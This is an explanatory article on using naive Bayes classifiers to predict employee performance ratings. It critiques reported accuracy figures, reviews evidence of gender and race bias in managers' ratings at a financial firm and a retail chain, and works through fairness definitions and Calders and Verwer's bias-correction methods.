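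Another dataset that Bajhzer and colleagues used covers 1,200 employees of INX Future Inc. It also includes the size of the last pay rise, which is among the features most strongly correlated with the rating, and they built new features from it. Whether this is leakage depends on whether the company decided the rise before or after the rating, and datasets often lack this information. The AI Governance Lab's *retainiq data*, a teaching document, notes that the IBM set has no official datasheet.

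### A review of ten studies

A review that collects such figures can make them look more reliable than they are. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of the Naive Bayes Method* (Chaerudin, Agtriadi and Luqman, 2025) concludes that naive Bayes classifies employees' performance indicators with 84% to 90% accuracy. But only four of the ten studies in its table classify employees or applicants. The others concern students, people on low incomes, medical patients (two studies), personal loans and Twitter posts.

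The four relevant studies report accuracy of 84% at a coffee shop, 86.7% for deciding which contract workers should become permanent, 90.8% at a concrete company and 80% for predicting recruitment. The recruitment figure is outside the range in the conclusion. According to the review, that study also found its model inaccurate because of large prediction errors. The review gives no baseline for any of the ten studies.

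Its references are unreliable too. The introduction cites a work by Smith and colleagues on performance indicators, but the number beside it leads to a paper on how students choose a specialisation. The next number, supposedly for a study of machine learning in personnel work, leads to a paper on filtering spam text messages. Chaerudin and colleagues make the reasonable point that results depend on the data and that other methods sometimes do better. Their table doesn't support a general accuracy figure for predicting employee performance.

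### How to test a reported accuracy

A reader can check for most of these problems without rerunning the analysis, first by looking for the majority-class baseline and the results for each rating.

Next, the reader should check when the employer recorded each feature. Researchers must leave out anything recorded after the rating, however well it predicts the rating. The teaching dataset has a column for whether a person's employment has ended, and Bajhzer and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the rating. An employer forecasting a current employee's next rating can't yet know whether that person's employment will end. The reader should also find out how the researchers produced the label, since dates alone won't show whether it is circular.

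A fair test trains the classifier on ratings up to one year and tests it on the following year's ratings, because an employer would have to use it to predict future ratings. Dividing the records at random can put the same person in both the training and test data. Fadhil's figures include a Kenyan study with 206 assessment reports from five years, which Fadhil treats as 206 employees. If some people had a report every year, a classifier could do well partly because it was trained on other reports about the same people.

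Researchers should also avoid using the test data to choose a model. Bajhzer and colleagues tried 12 versions of their network on each dataset and highlighted the best. On the teaching dataset, the original network scored 93.62% and the best versions 96.81%, a difference of three people out of 94. With 12 versions, at least one was likely to classify a few more people correctly by luck. To find out whether the improvement is real, the researchers would have to test the chosen version on people whose data they had not used to train or choose it.

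A model that works at one employer may not work at another, where managers may rate differently and the same job title may mean different work. Bajhzer and colleagues used three datasets but trained a new network on each, so they tested whether their procedure can be repeated, not whether a finished model transfers. In the largest dataset, they predicted training scores rather than performance ratings. An employer who buys a ready-made model needs results from an organisation whose data wasn't used to train it.

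Finally, the errors may fall mainly on one group. Suppose a test set has 100 men and 100 women, and managers gave high ratings to 20 people in each group. A classifier misses two of the highly rated men and ten of the highly rated women, and gets everyone else right. Its accuracy is 94%, but it finds 90% of the highly rated men and only 50% of the highly rated women. A promotion list based on its predictions would have 18 men and 10 women. This comparison still assumes that the managers' ratings are correct.

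### What naive Bayes offers a small employer

These problems come mostly from the data and the tests, so a more complicated classifier would have them too. Naive Bayes has advantages for an employer with few records and no data specialists. Hanani and colleagues chose it because it is simple, fast, easy to explain and able to run on an ordinary computer.

The TVRI model also has few numbers to estimate. For each of its eight numerical features, it needs an average and a measure of spread in each of the three classes, which makes 48 numbers, plus the share of people in each class. The first network that Bajhzer and colleagues trained on the teaching set had 8,192 connections between its two hidden layers alone, and they had data on fewer than 220 people to train it. A model with so many adjustable numbers can easily memorise chance patterns in a small dataset.

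A small training set still limits what naive Bayes can learn. Kandil and colleagues describe a system for sales companies by Deo and Mahfouz (2023), who trained a Bayesian classifier on 30 employees and tested it on 400. The classifier was 65% accurate, far below the main figures in other studies, but testing on more than ten times as many people as were in the training set is harder than what most of these studies attempted.

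Because the classifier is quick to train, an employer can retrain it every year and check last year's forecasts against the new ratings. If the features are categories, a manager or an employee representative could also look through its table of counts. They might notice, for instance, that no woman in the training data had a top rating, and ask why before anyone used the predictions.

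## What managers' ratings record at two large employers

An accuracy figure measures how well predictions match the ratings on file, so it can be no more trustworthy than the managers who gave those ratings. Two research teams have examined ratings in employers' records, one at a multinational financial services firm and one at a North American retail chain. Both found gaps between groups of employees and had some way to investigate the causes.

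### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose Maria Keller, the support engineer with a rating of 3, has a full-time colleague with a rating of 4. Their manager may have rated equally good work differently, which is rater bias. Or the manager may have given the colleague the most important customers, and so more chances to do something impressive, which is unequal opportunity. The ratings would then be accurate, but Keller never had the same chance to earn a 4. Or the colleague may have done better work with the same chances, which is a real difference in performance.

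A classifier trained on the ratings learns the gap whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Only rater bias is label bias, because it alone makes the recorded rating misrepresent the work the person did. If Keller's problem is the customers she gets, a better rating form would not help her.

Researchers have several ways to tell these explanations apart, and each leaves something open:

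| Comparison | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of two groups under the same managers | A gap that strict or lenient managers don't explain | Which of the three explanations is right |
| Ratings by managers of different races or sexes | Bias that depends on who the manager is | Bias that all managers share |
| Ratings against measured output | Rater bias | Whether a gap in output comes from unequal opportunity |
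| Forecasts against later performance | Forecasts that were too low for one group | Bias in the later measure, if it is also a rating |
| Pay or promotion at equal ratings | Unequal treatment after the rating | Whether the ratings were fair |

### The year without self-ratings

At many employers, people rate themselves first, and their manager sees that rating before giving the official one. A manager who sees a self-rating of 3 may then give a rating closer to 3, an effect called anchoring. If women rate themselves more modestly than men, anchoring could lower their official ratings too.

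Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied this at a US-based financial services firm with offices in more than 20 countries. Managers there rate staff from 1 to 5, and the firm asks them to give about 5% of staff a 5 and 25% a 4. The firm uses the ratings to help decide bonuses, promotions and places on leadership programmes.

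Managers saw the self-ratings before giving their own in 2015, 2017 and 2018, but not in 2016. Bohnet and colleagues' earlier working paper attributes the change to a shortage of time, and a summary by Harvard Kennedy School to a software glitch. Neither explanation is related to how well people worked. Employees didn't know about the change when they rated themselves, and their average self-rating, 3.52, was the same as in the other years.

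The working paper, whose figures may differ slightly from the published ones, covers about 38,000 annual reviews from the three ordinary years and 11,700 from 2016. Many employees outside the Americas did not disclose their race, so the comparisons by race use only about three quarters of the reviews. These are the averages for the ordinary years:

| | Self-rating | Manager's rating | Difference |
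|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.59 | 3.27 | 0.32 |
| White women | 3.52 | 3.30 | 0.22 |
| Men of colour | 3.57 | 3.22 | 0.35 |
| Women of colour | 3.42 | 3.17 | 0.25 |

Women rated themselves lower than men did, but managers marked women down by less, and White women received slightly higher ratings from managers than White men. Men of colour rated themselves almost as highly as White men, but managers gave them lower ratings. Women of colour had the lowest average for both self-ratings and managers' ratings.

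Some managers are stricter than others, and groups may be spread unevenly among them. Bohnet and colleagues therefore adjusted for the manager, region, job level and year. After this adjustment, White women were rated 0.04 points higher than White men, men of colour 0.07 lower and women of colour 0.08 lower. These are small gaps on a five-point scale. Raising the ratings of about 8 in every 100 women of colour by one point would have closed the last gap.

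When managers couldn't see the self-ratings, they gave slightly lower ratings, by about 0.04 points after adjustment. The correlation between self-ratings and managers' ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.41. Both changes suggest that self-ratings normally have some influence. But every manager lost access to the self-ratings in the same year, so something else about 2016 could have lowered the ratings.

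The adjusted gender gap changed by only 0.003 points and the race gap by 0.001, each with a margin of error of about 0.035, so the study can rule out a large effect on either gap but not a very small one. Managers had already been offsetting women's modest self-ratings in ordinary years, which left little to correct. The self-ratings also contained almost no racial gap that managers could have copied.

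Managers also seem to have turned to the previous year's rating as another anchor. In 2016, the correlation between an employee's rating and their rating from the year before rose from 0.38 to 0.43.

New employees have no earlier rating, so Bohnet and colleagues looked at them separately. In 2016, female newcomers of colour received about the same adjusted ratings as White men, while male newcomers of colour received ratings 0.20 points lower. Hiding self-ratings may therefore help women of colour who have no history at the firm. But the adjusted figures for 2016 use only 787 reviews, and a direct test of whether women of colour gained more than others that year gave a p-value of 0.14, which means a result at least this strong would occur about one time in seven if there were no real effect. Bohnet and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

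Even without self-ratings, the correlation of 0.41 was high compared with other workplaces. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis of 115 samples, found an average correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings. Managers at this firm may have told employees during the year how they were doing, or the previous year's rating may have influenced both the employees and their managers.

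### The gap for Black employees in the United States

The race gap came mainly from the firm's US offices, where nearly everyone had disclosed their race. In ordinary years, managers there gave White employees an average rating of 3.29, Asian employees 3.23, Latinx employees 3.16 and Black employees 2.99. The gap between Black and White employees was 0.30 points in managers' ratings and 0.20 points in self-ratings, where Black employees also scored lower.

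A gap of 0.30 points can matter a good deal when an employer applies a cut-off. It is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, a common measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If ratings followed a bell curve and 30% of White employees had a 4 or 5, a gap of this size would mean that only about 18% of Black employees did. An analyst who split the ratings into "high" and "not high" to train a classifier would build that difference into the training data.

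Bohnet and colleagues also expressed the gap by raising the ratings of randomly chosen Black employees in the data by one point until the difference from White employees disappeared. They had to raise the ratings of between 22% and 28% of Black employees. The upper figure is nearly equivalent to the adjusted gap of 0.28 points, since raising 28 ratings in 100 by one point raises the average by 0.28. At the lower figure, a gap of about 0.06 remains that is not statistically significant. It would be significant with more data, so 28% is the better description.

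The study cannot establish why managers gave these ratings. The firm had no objective measure of performance to compare them with, so Bohnet and colleagues avoid calling the gaps "discrimination". They also had no information about the meetings in which managers calibrate ratings before finalizing them. The events of 2016 tested only whether self-ratings influenced managers' ratings, and largely ruled out that influence as the source of the race gap. Rater bias, unequal opportunity and real differences in performance all remain possible explanations.

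### Performance and potential at a retail chain

An appraisal may also include a forecast. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Their managers used a Nine Box grid, a common form that rates people as low, medium or high on performance and potential. The performance rating covered the past year, and managers could often base it on sales, stock levels or losses from theft. They received little guidance on how to judge potential, meaning what someone might contribute in future.

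Women made up 48% of the chain's department managers, 35% of its store managers and 14% of its district managers. Each year the company promoted 12.6% of the men in the sample and 11.0% of the women, a gap of 1.64 percentage points.

Past performance can't explain that gap, because women had better performance ratings than men. They were 7.4% more likely to have the top performance rating and 21% less likely to have the lowest. But they were 12% more likely to have the lowest potential rating and 28% less likely to have the highest.

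Potential counted for more when the company chose whom to promote. Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) reports how often it promoted people in each box of the grid. These are the figures for people with a high performance rating:

| Potential rating | Share of all men | Share of all women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |
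| Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |

The company was at least three times as likely to promote a top performer with a medium potential rating as one with a low potential rating. It promoted top performers with low potential ratings slightly less often than medium performers with the same potential rating. About 60% of the top-performing women had a low potential rating, compared with half of the top-performing men.

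Benson and colleagues predicted promotions with and without the potential ratings to see how much of the promotion gap the ratings explain. Adding the ratings reduced the unexplained gap between women and men by 53%. The reduction was 48% when they also controlled for performance ratings, 46% with age, race and length of service added, and 33% when they compared people at the same location. The commonly quoted figure of "about half" is near the top of this range.

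"Explain" here refers to a statistical association, which doesn't establish that a low potential rating caused anyone to miss a promotion. A manager who already has a successor in mind may rate that person's potential higher for that reason. The 2022 paper also gives each month the rating finalised at the end of the relevant fiscal year. If that means the year in progress, some promotions came before the ratings that are supposed to explain them, which is the same problem that leakage causes for a classifier.

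### Did the forecasts come true?

Researchers can check a forecast, unlike a judgement of past work, against what happens later. If women at the chain really had less potential, they should have gone on to perform worse than men with the same ratings.

Benson and colleagues compared women and men who had the same performance and potential ratings. Twelve months later, the women's performance ratings were 0.03 points higher than the men's on the three-point scale. That difference is small, but potential ratings also predict only small differences. Among people with the same current performance, those rated medium potential scored only 0.09 points higher a year later than those rated low. By this measure, managers had underrated women's potential by about a third of the step from low to medium.

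The women had better results, but a year later managers still rated their potential 0.05 points below that of men who had started with the same ratings. The pattern also held for women whom the company had promoted.

The later performance rating is also a manager's judgement, which is an obvious weakness. Managers might have inflated women's performance ratings, perhaps to make up for low potential ratings. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the company didn't show employees their ratings, so a generous rating could not have improved morale.

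Sales figures give a better answer. The study had both Nine Box ratings and sales per hour for 1,062 workers, with sales measured against a goal that the company set centrally for each location, month and shift. Women's sales relative to the goal were about 10% higher than men's. Their performance ratings were 0.10 points higher, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower. Managers' opinions are not part of the sales figures, so this is good evidence that women's higher performance ratings reflected real work. However, the sales data cover fewer than 4% of the study's employees and don't measure how well someone would run a store.

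A defender of the ratings could also reply that potential means the ability to lead a region or a company in ten or twenty years, which data from 2011 to 2015 can't test. Benson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the chain mostly used the ratings for routine steps, such as promoting an assistant department manager to department manager. For such decisions, performance over the next year or so is a fair test.

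The gap persisted among older workers and in promotions that didn't require a move, so it is unlikely that most of it came from women turning down promotions because of their children. Men left more often than women, especially after the company had passed them over.

That last fact suggests one reason for the men's higher ratings. Managers also recorded how likely they thought each person was to leave, and they gave higher potential ratings to people they feared losing. A potential rating may therefore partly reflect an employee's bargaining position. Benson, Li and Shue's *Data and Code* (2025), the study's data deposit, names this retention motive and stereotyping as the two mechanisms behind the gap. Retention seems to be the smaller of the two, since controlling for the recorded risk of leaving reduces the gender gap in potential ratings by only 12% to 14%.

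As evidence of stereotyping, Benson and colleagues cite an experiment by Player and colleagues (2019), in which people forecast greater leadership potential for male applicants than for women with identical résumés. Such an experiment can isolate bias better than personnel records can, because the candidates differ only in gender. But someone reading a résumé for a few minutes knows much less than a manager who has worked with a person for a year.

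The evidence on whether the chain promoted the wrong people is weaker. Benson and colleagues used changes in the number of vacancies to study borderline candidates, who are promoted when there are many openings but not when there are few. They conclude that borderline women did better than borderline men. In the supplement, they estimate that promotion raised these women's next performance rating by 0.03 points and lowered the men's by 0.02, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

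Despite the bias, the potential ratings contained useful information. Benson and colleagues calculated that ignoring them would nearly close the promotion gap but also lower the expected performance of the people promoted.

### Other evidence on gender

*Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, a preprint on 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company, found a different pattern from the retail chain's. Men received higher ratings for both performance and potential. The preprint describes the differences as small to very small, and they varied with the mix of women and men in the department. Both ratings were linked to promotion in similar ways for women and men.

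Reviews of many workplaces also find little average difference between men's and women's ratings. Bowen, Swim and Jacobs (2000) found little overall gender bias in performance appraisals. Bohnet and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by Joshi and colleagues (2015) that found a small gap in favour of men and large variation between studies.

An average near zero could hide strong effects in opposite directions. At the retail chain, someone who looked only at performance ratings would have concluded that managers slightly favoured women. An employer therefore can't rely on the general finding and has to check its own records of the particular rating it plans to use as a label.

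### Other evidence on race

*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985), the best-known early review of race and ratings, combined 74 studies of White raters, covering 17,159 employees, and 14 studies of Black raters, covering 2,428. After a correction for measurement error, the correlation between an employee's race and rating was 0.183 with White raters and −0.220 with Black raters. The opposite signs mean that raters in each group tended to rate employees of their own race higher.

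For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.183 corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. This is close to the gap between White and Black employees in the US offices of the firm that Bohnet and colleagues studied, though they did not correct for measurement error.

The change of sign is hard to explain if the whole gap comes from real differences in performance, because those should look the same to every rater. But the two sets of studies mostly covered different people in different workplaces, so the differences in performance may not have been the same in Black supervisors' teams. To rule this out, researchers need Black and White raters who judge the same employees.

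Kraiger and Ford also found that the effect was more likely in real workplaces than in laboratories, and more likely where Black employees were a small part of the workforce. Both conditions apply to the financial firm's US offices, which had about 14 reviews of White employees for each review of a Black employee.

More recent evidence fits less well with the idea that people simply prefer their own group. In the financial firm's worldwide data, the gap between White employees and employees of colour was almost the same under White managers as under managers of colour. Pearce and Xu (2012), in *Rating Performance or Contesting Status*, tested the idea on 358 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in ten organisations. Supervisors rated dissimilar subordinates lower only when the subordinate belonged to a group with higher social status than the supervisor's own, which Pearce and Xu interpret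 as a defence of the supervisor's position. If they are right, an employer can't predict the direction of bias from the manager's race or sex alone.

### The case for real differences

US federal agencies have blamed rater bias for racial disparities in their employees' performance ratings. Critics argue that the gaps in ratings match gaps in objective measures. They point to research in which Black employees on average scored lower on job knowledge tests, work samples and counts of work done, and had more absences. They also dispute the pattern that Kraiger and Ford found, and say that both Black and White raters generally rate White employees higher.

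The critics' strongest argument is that the gap in ratings is consistently smaller than the gap in measured work. If supervisors marked Black employees down unfairly, the gap in ratings should be larger. A smaller gap would mean that supervisors are, if anything, lenient towards Black employees.

Some independent evidence supports them. In a university thesis, *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, Mracek (2011) compared ratings with hands-on tests of parts of the job. Supervisors from the majority group did not underrate minority employees. Supervisors and colleagues both rated minority employees higher than the tests justified.

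*The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1990) combined 25 studies to see how closely ratings followed objective measures of work. The two were more strongly correlated for Black employees than for White employees. This might mean that White employees' ratings depended more on other things, such as how well the supervisor liked them. The correlations cannot show whether ratings were too low on average, because a supervisor who took one point off every Black employee's rating would leave the correlation among Black employees unchanged.

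The critics' evidence is a good reason not to treat every gap in ratings as proof of biased managers. It is less useful for judging whether employees had equal opportunities, because an objective count records how many sales someone made, but not who chose their customers, hours or training. Bohnet and colleagues cite a 2017 study of cashiers in French grocery stores by Glover, Pallais and Pariente, which describes discrimination as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people work less well under a manager who is biased against them, the bias lowers their actual output, and an objective measure will accurately record the difference.

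The measures also vary in how objective they are. Customer satisfaction scores are numerical, but they can reflect customers' prejudices too. Absence is easy to count, but it may reflect illness or parental leave rather than poor work, a point at issue in the lawsuit over Meta's 2026 layoffs. A test of job knowledge covers only part of what a supervisor sees in a year, which may be one reason gaps in test scores are larger than gaps in ratings.

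The dispute is partly about which comparison matters. Good objective measures, where they exist, can settle whether a manager rated the work fairly. But ratings and output records can't show whether the employer gave people a fair chance to do that work without data on who received which assignments. Neither study of the two large employers had such data for most of the workforce.

### How far two supervisors agree

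Bias would be easier to identify if ratings were otherwise precise. For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings was 0.52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). The newest meta-analysis, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, reports 0.65 but recommends using figures for the specific job rather than one overall average.

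Part of the increase may depend on which raters a study includes. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that many earlier studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior manager who knew the employee less well. They kept only the 22 samples in which both raters supervised the person directly, and also found a reliability of 0.65. For administrative ratings, which are made in the ordinary running of an organisation, they found 0.60, well above Salgado and Moscoso's 0.45. It is therefore uncertain how closely supervisors' ratings in an employer's own files will agree.

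Random disagreement between supervisors can't explain a gap between large groups, because it averages out. If individual ratings contain random errors of about half a point, the average for 1,000 people is typically off by less than 0.02 points. A bias that most managers share stays in the average, however many ratings the employer collects.

Disagreement between supervisors limits how well any forecast of true performance can match a single supervisor's ratings. In the usual model, each rating is the sum of a component on which both supervisors agree and an error specific to one of them. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, the shared component correlates with either one's ratings at the square root of 0.60, or about 0.77. A forecast can exceed that correlation only if it also predicts the supervisor's own errors.

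Suppose a firm labels the upper half of its ratings "high" and the lower half "not high". If the ratings follow a bell curve, a classifier that perfectly predicted the shared component, meaning the performance on which supervisors agree, would match one supervisor's label for about 78% of employees. This limit is higher when one label is much more common than the other, because always guessing the common label is then right more often. A classifier that scores far above the limit may have learned a particular manager's habits or benefited from data leakage, since better prediction of the shared component can't raise accuracy that far.

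### Equal ratings, unequal rewards

An employer that removed all bias from its ratings could still use them unfairly. Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, analysed personnel data from a large service organisation and found that women and minority employees received smaller pay increases than White men with the same performance ratings. Castilla calls this performance-reward bias. It arises after the appraisal, so an audit of the ratings alone would miss it.

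The comparison assumes that equal ratings mean equal performance. If managers had also underrated women and minority employees, those with the same ratings as White men would have done better work, and the unfairness in pay would be larger than the measured gap. If managers had rated them leniently, the unfairness would be smaller than the gap.

At the retail chain, by contrast, women and men with the same performance and potential ratings gained about equally from a higher rating, and much of the disadvantage came from the potential ratings themselves. Two employers can thus have similar gaps in pay or promotion for different reasons, and a correction that works at one may have no effect at the other.

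This matters to an analyst who distrusts managers' ratings and wants a more reliable label from payroll data. Pay rises and promotions are exact and easy to extract, and Jantan and colleagues in Malaysia used recommendations for promotion as their label. At an employer like the one Castilla studied, a classifier trained on pay rises would learn the bias in rewards even if every rating had been fair. At the retail chain, a classifier trained on promotions would learn from biased judgements of potential, while one trained on performance ratings would learn from scores that were slightly higher for women.

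## Three ways to correct a biased naive Bayes classifier

An analyst who suspects that managers rated women unfairly usually can't have the work judged again, so any correction has to be made in the data or the classifier. Computer scientists began working on this problem in the late 2000s, and naive Bayes was one of the first classifiers they adapted.

### How label bias survives a test

Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group perform well. Managers rate all 50 of these men highly but mark down 10 of the 50 women. A classifier then reproduces every rating.

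| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Perform well | 50 | 50 |
| Rated high | 50 | 40 |
| Predicted high | 50 | 40 |
| Share of highly rated people identified | 100% | 100% |
| Share of good performers identified | 100% | 80% |

The classifier is 100% accurate for both groups when tested against the ratings, but 95% accurate (190 of 200 people) when tested against actual performance. All ten people it misclassifies are women who perform well, so it misses 20% of the good performers among the women and none among the men.

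A better classifier would score lower on the test. If it predicted "high" for five of the ten women whom managers had marked down, the analyst would count five errors and calculate an accuracy of 97.5%.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a screening program at St George's hospital medical school that copied past decisions. Staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often. The school built the program from records of these decisions, and it came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. The association remained after the applicants' English had improved.

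### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group:

P(predicted high | woman) = P(predicted high | man)

Equal opportunity concerns only the people with a high label. The classifier must identify the same share of them in each group, so recall must be equal:

P(predicted high | rated high, woman) = P(predicted high | rated high, man)

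Calibration concerns the score before the analyst applies a cut-off. Of the people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should have a high rating, whichever group they belong to:

P(rated high | score s, woman) = P(rated high | score s, man) = s

The classifier that copies the ratings satisfies equal opportunity and calibration perfectly, because both compare its output with the recorded label. It fails demographic parity, since it predicts "high" for 50% of men and 40% of women. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it is the only one of these criteria that can reveal the managers' bias. But the classifier would fail it by the same margin if the ratings were correct and a smaller share of women than men performed well.

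The choice of criterion therefore depends on whether the analyst trusts the labels. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) note that requiring predictions to be independent of a protected trait implies that the training labels may be unfair. They contrast this with criteria that assume the labels are fair.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

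An analyst can't simply demand all the criteria at once. Suppose the firm replaces the perfect copy with a more realistic classifier that scores everyone either 0.7 or 0.2. It is calibrated for both groups, and the cut-off is 0.5.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.7 | 60 people, 42 rated high | 40 people, 28 rated high |
| Score of 0.2 | 40 people, 8 rated high | 60 people, 12 rated high |
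| Recall | 42 of 50, or 84% | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| False positive rate | 18 of 50, or 36% | 12 of 60, or 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a high rating who receive a "high" prediction. A score of 0.7 means the same for men and women, but the classifier misses 30% of highly rated women and 16% of highly rated men.

The analyst could raise recall for women by also predicting "high" for half of the women with a score of 0.2. That would identify about 6 more highly rated women, for a total of 34 out of 40 (85%). But only 34 of the 70 women predicted "high" (49%) would then have a high rating, compared with 70% of the men predicted "high". The false positive rate for women would rise to 60%.

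The arithmetic behind this is general. If p is the share of a group with a high rating, v the precision and r the recall, then

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × r

If v and r are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless v is 1, which means there are no false positives. In the example, calibration fixes v at 0.7 for both groups, so the error rates can't all be equal. Makhlouf and colleagues review several formal proofs that fairness definitions like these can't all be met at the same time.

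The two criteria conflict at this firm only because the managers rated the work unfairly. With fair ratings, p would be 0.5 for both groups, and one classifier could satisfy both criteria.

### What deleting the protected feature achieves

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Calders and Verwer looked for ways to make predictions independent of a protected trait when the labels came from biased decisions. The paper won a Test of Time Award (TU Delft, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*, 2020). The same researchers work through the methods with detailed counts in a later chapter, *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (2013).

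Their discrimination score is the share of men who get a positive prediction minus the share of women who do, so zero means demographic parity. The chapter's main example uses US census data on 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. The label is whether someone has a high income. In the test set, 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women did, a gap of 19.1 percentage points.

Ordinary naive Bayes widened the gap. With the cut-off set to keep the total number of positive predictions about right, it predicted a high income for 31.7% of men and 8.5% of women, a gap of 23.2 points. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the gap was only 13.6 points because far fewer people of either sex received a positive prediction. Women's chance of a high income relative to men's still fell at that cut-off, from 36% in the census labels to 31% in the predictions.

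Verwer and Calders then deleted sex from the data. They also changed "wife" to "husband" in the column on family relationships, since "wife" would have revealed a person's sex. The gap shrank only from 23.2 to 21.6 points. Proxies such as occupation remained in the data.

Suppose that at the invented firm, 60 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men work part-time, and that hours have nothing to do with ratings within either sex. Of the part-timers, 24 women and 5 men have high ratings, so part-timers make up 29 of the 90 highly rated people, or 32%. They make up 41 of the 110 people without high ratings, or 37%. Naive Bayes without a column for sex therefore lowers a part-timer's odds of a high rating by about 14%. It does so only because more part-timers are women and managers marked women down.

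Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, give Amazon's abandoned recruitment program as an example. It learned from ten years of résumés, mostly men's, and marked down any that contained the word "women's" or named a women's college. Morse and colleagues recommend deleting protected features, but only after checking which other features correlate with them, and suggest caution with any correlation above about 0.5.

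In the example, the correlation between sex and part-time work is 0.52, so the check would flag part-time work. If 50 women worked part-time instead of 60, the correlation would be 0.44 and the feature would pass, but naive Bayes would still lower a part-timer's odds by about 13%. Several weak proxies can also together identify someone's sex even when none does so alone, and deleting them all would discard useful information.

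Verwer and Calders conclude that deleting data on sex can make matters worse. The classifier still discriminates, but nobody can measure or correct the gap.

### Separate cut-offs for women and men

The simplest of the three methods in the chapter leaves the probabilities alone and changes the cut-offs. The program starts at 0.5 for both groups and repeats these steps:

1. Count the positive predictions and compare them with the number of positive labels in the data.
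2. If there are too many, raise the men's cut-off by 0.01. Otherwise, lower the women's cut-off by 0.01.
3. Recalculate the discrimination score, and stop when it reaches zero.

The comparison in the first step keeps the total roughly constant. Verwer and Calders argue that a bank using such a program wouldn't want to change the number of loans it grants. The same applies to an employer with a fixed number of promotions.

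Maria Keller, the support engineer with a probability of 0.31, would move onto the shortlist if the women's cut-off fell to 0.30. A man with the same probability would stay off it, because the correction changes only the women's cut-off and not the probabilities the classifier calculates.

In their original paper, Calders and Verwer instead describe this approach as changing the probability of a positive decision. Kamishima and colleagues explain why the two descriptions are closely related. Multiplying women's prior odds by 2.33 has the same effect as lowering their cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30. Keller's odds would rise from 0.45 to about 1.05, just over the ordinary cut-off of 1 (a probability of 0.50).

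The accuracy figures below are calculated from the chapter's counts and allow a comparison on the census test set. The figure for separate cut-offs is approximate because it assumes exactly equal rates for women and men.

| Classifier | Women predicted high | Men predicted high | Discrimination score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with sex | 8.5% | 31.7% | 23.2 points | 82.8% |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 9.6% | 31.2% | 21.6 points | 82.7% |
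| Separate cut-offs | 24% | 24% | About 0 | About 77% |
| Always "not high" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 76.4% |

Separate cut-offs removed the gap but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, which left the classifier barely better than the majority-class baseline. That baseline also satisfies demographic parity, because it denies everyone, so a discrimination score of zero does not show that a classifier is useful.

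The correction reduced the share of high-income women that naive Bayes missed from 54% to 17%, but increased the share of high-income men it missed from 32% to 54%.

Verwer and Calders reply that these error rates rely on the biased labels. If women and men deserved high labels equally often and the total number of high labels stayed the same, 690 women in the test set should have had a high label but didn't, and 690 men had one they shouldn't have. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the corrected classifier missed 53% of deserving women and 54% of deserving men.

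That estimate depends on Verwer and Calders's assumption that the 690 women were typical of all women with a low label, few of whom received a positive prediction. If bias had instead given deserving women low labels at random, the 690 would resemble the 590 women who kept their high label, and the classifier predicted a high income for 83% of those. It would then have missed only about 17% of the deserving women, and the near-equality with men would disappear.

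The census is also an awkward test of label bias because its label is a person's income, which is a fact, rather than a manager's opinion. Women may have earned less because employers treated them unfairly, but the label is still a correct record of what they earned.

### One model for each group

Separate cut-offs don't stop the classifier from using proxies. Calders and Verwer's second approach addresses this better by training one naive Bayes model on men and another on women. The program then classifies each person with the model for their sex.

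At the invented firm, using separate models for women and men removes the penalty for part-time work. 60% of the women with high ratings work part-time, and so do 60% of the other women. Working part-time therefore has no effect on the women's model's predictions, and it has none on the men's either. The pooled model penalised part-timers only because it compared a mostly female group with a mostly male one.

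Men would still do better overall, because more of them have high ratings. The program corrects this by adjusting the counts from which each model takes its prior. Kamishima and colleagues set out the procedure, which begins here with 40 highly rated women and 60 others, and 50 men of each kind:

1. Classify everyone and calculate the discrimination score.
2. If there are fewer positive predictions than positive labels, add 1% of the number of men without a high rating to the count of highly rated women. That changes the women's counts from 40 and 60 to 40.5 and 59.5.
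3. Otherwise, move 1% of the number of highly rated women out of the count of highly rated men. That changes the men's counts from 50 and 50 to 49.6 and 50.4.
4. Recalculate the models and repeat until the discrimination score is close to zero.

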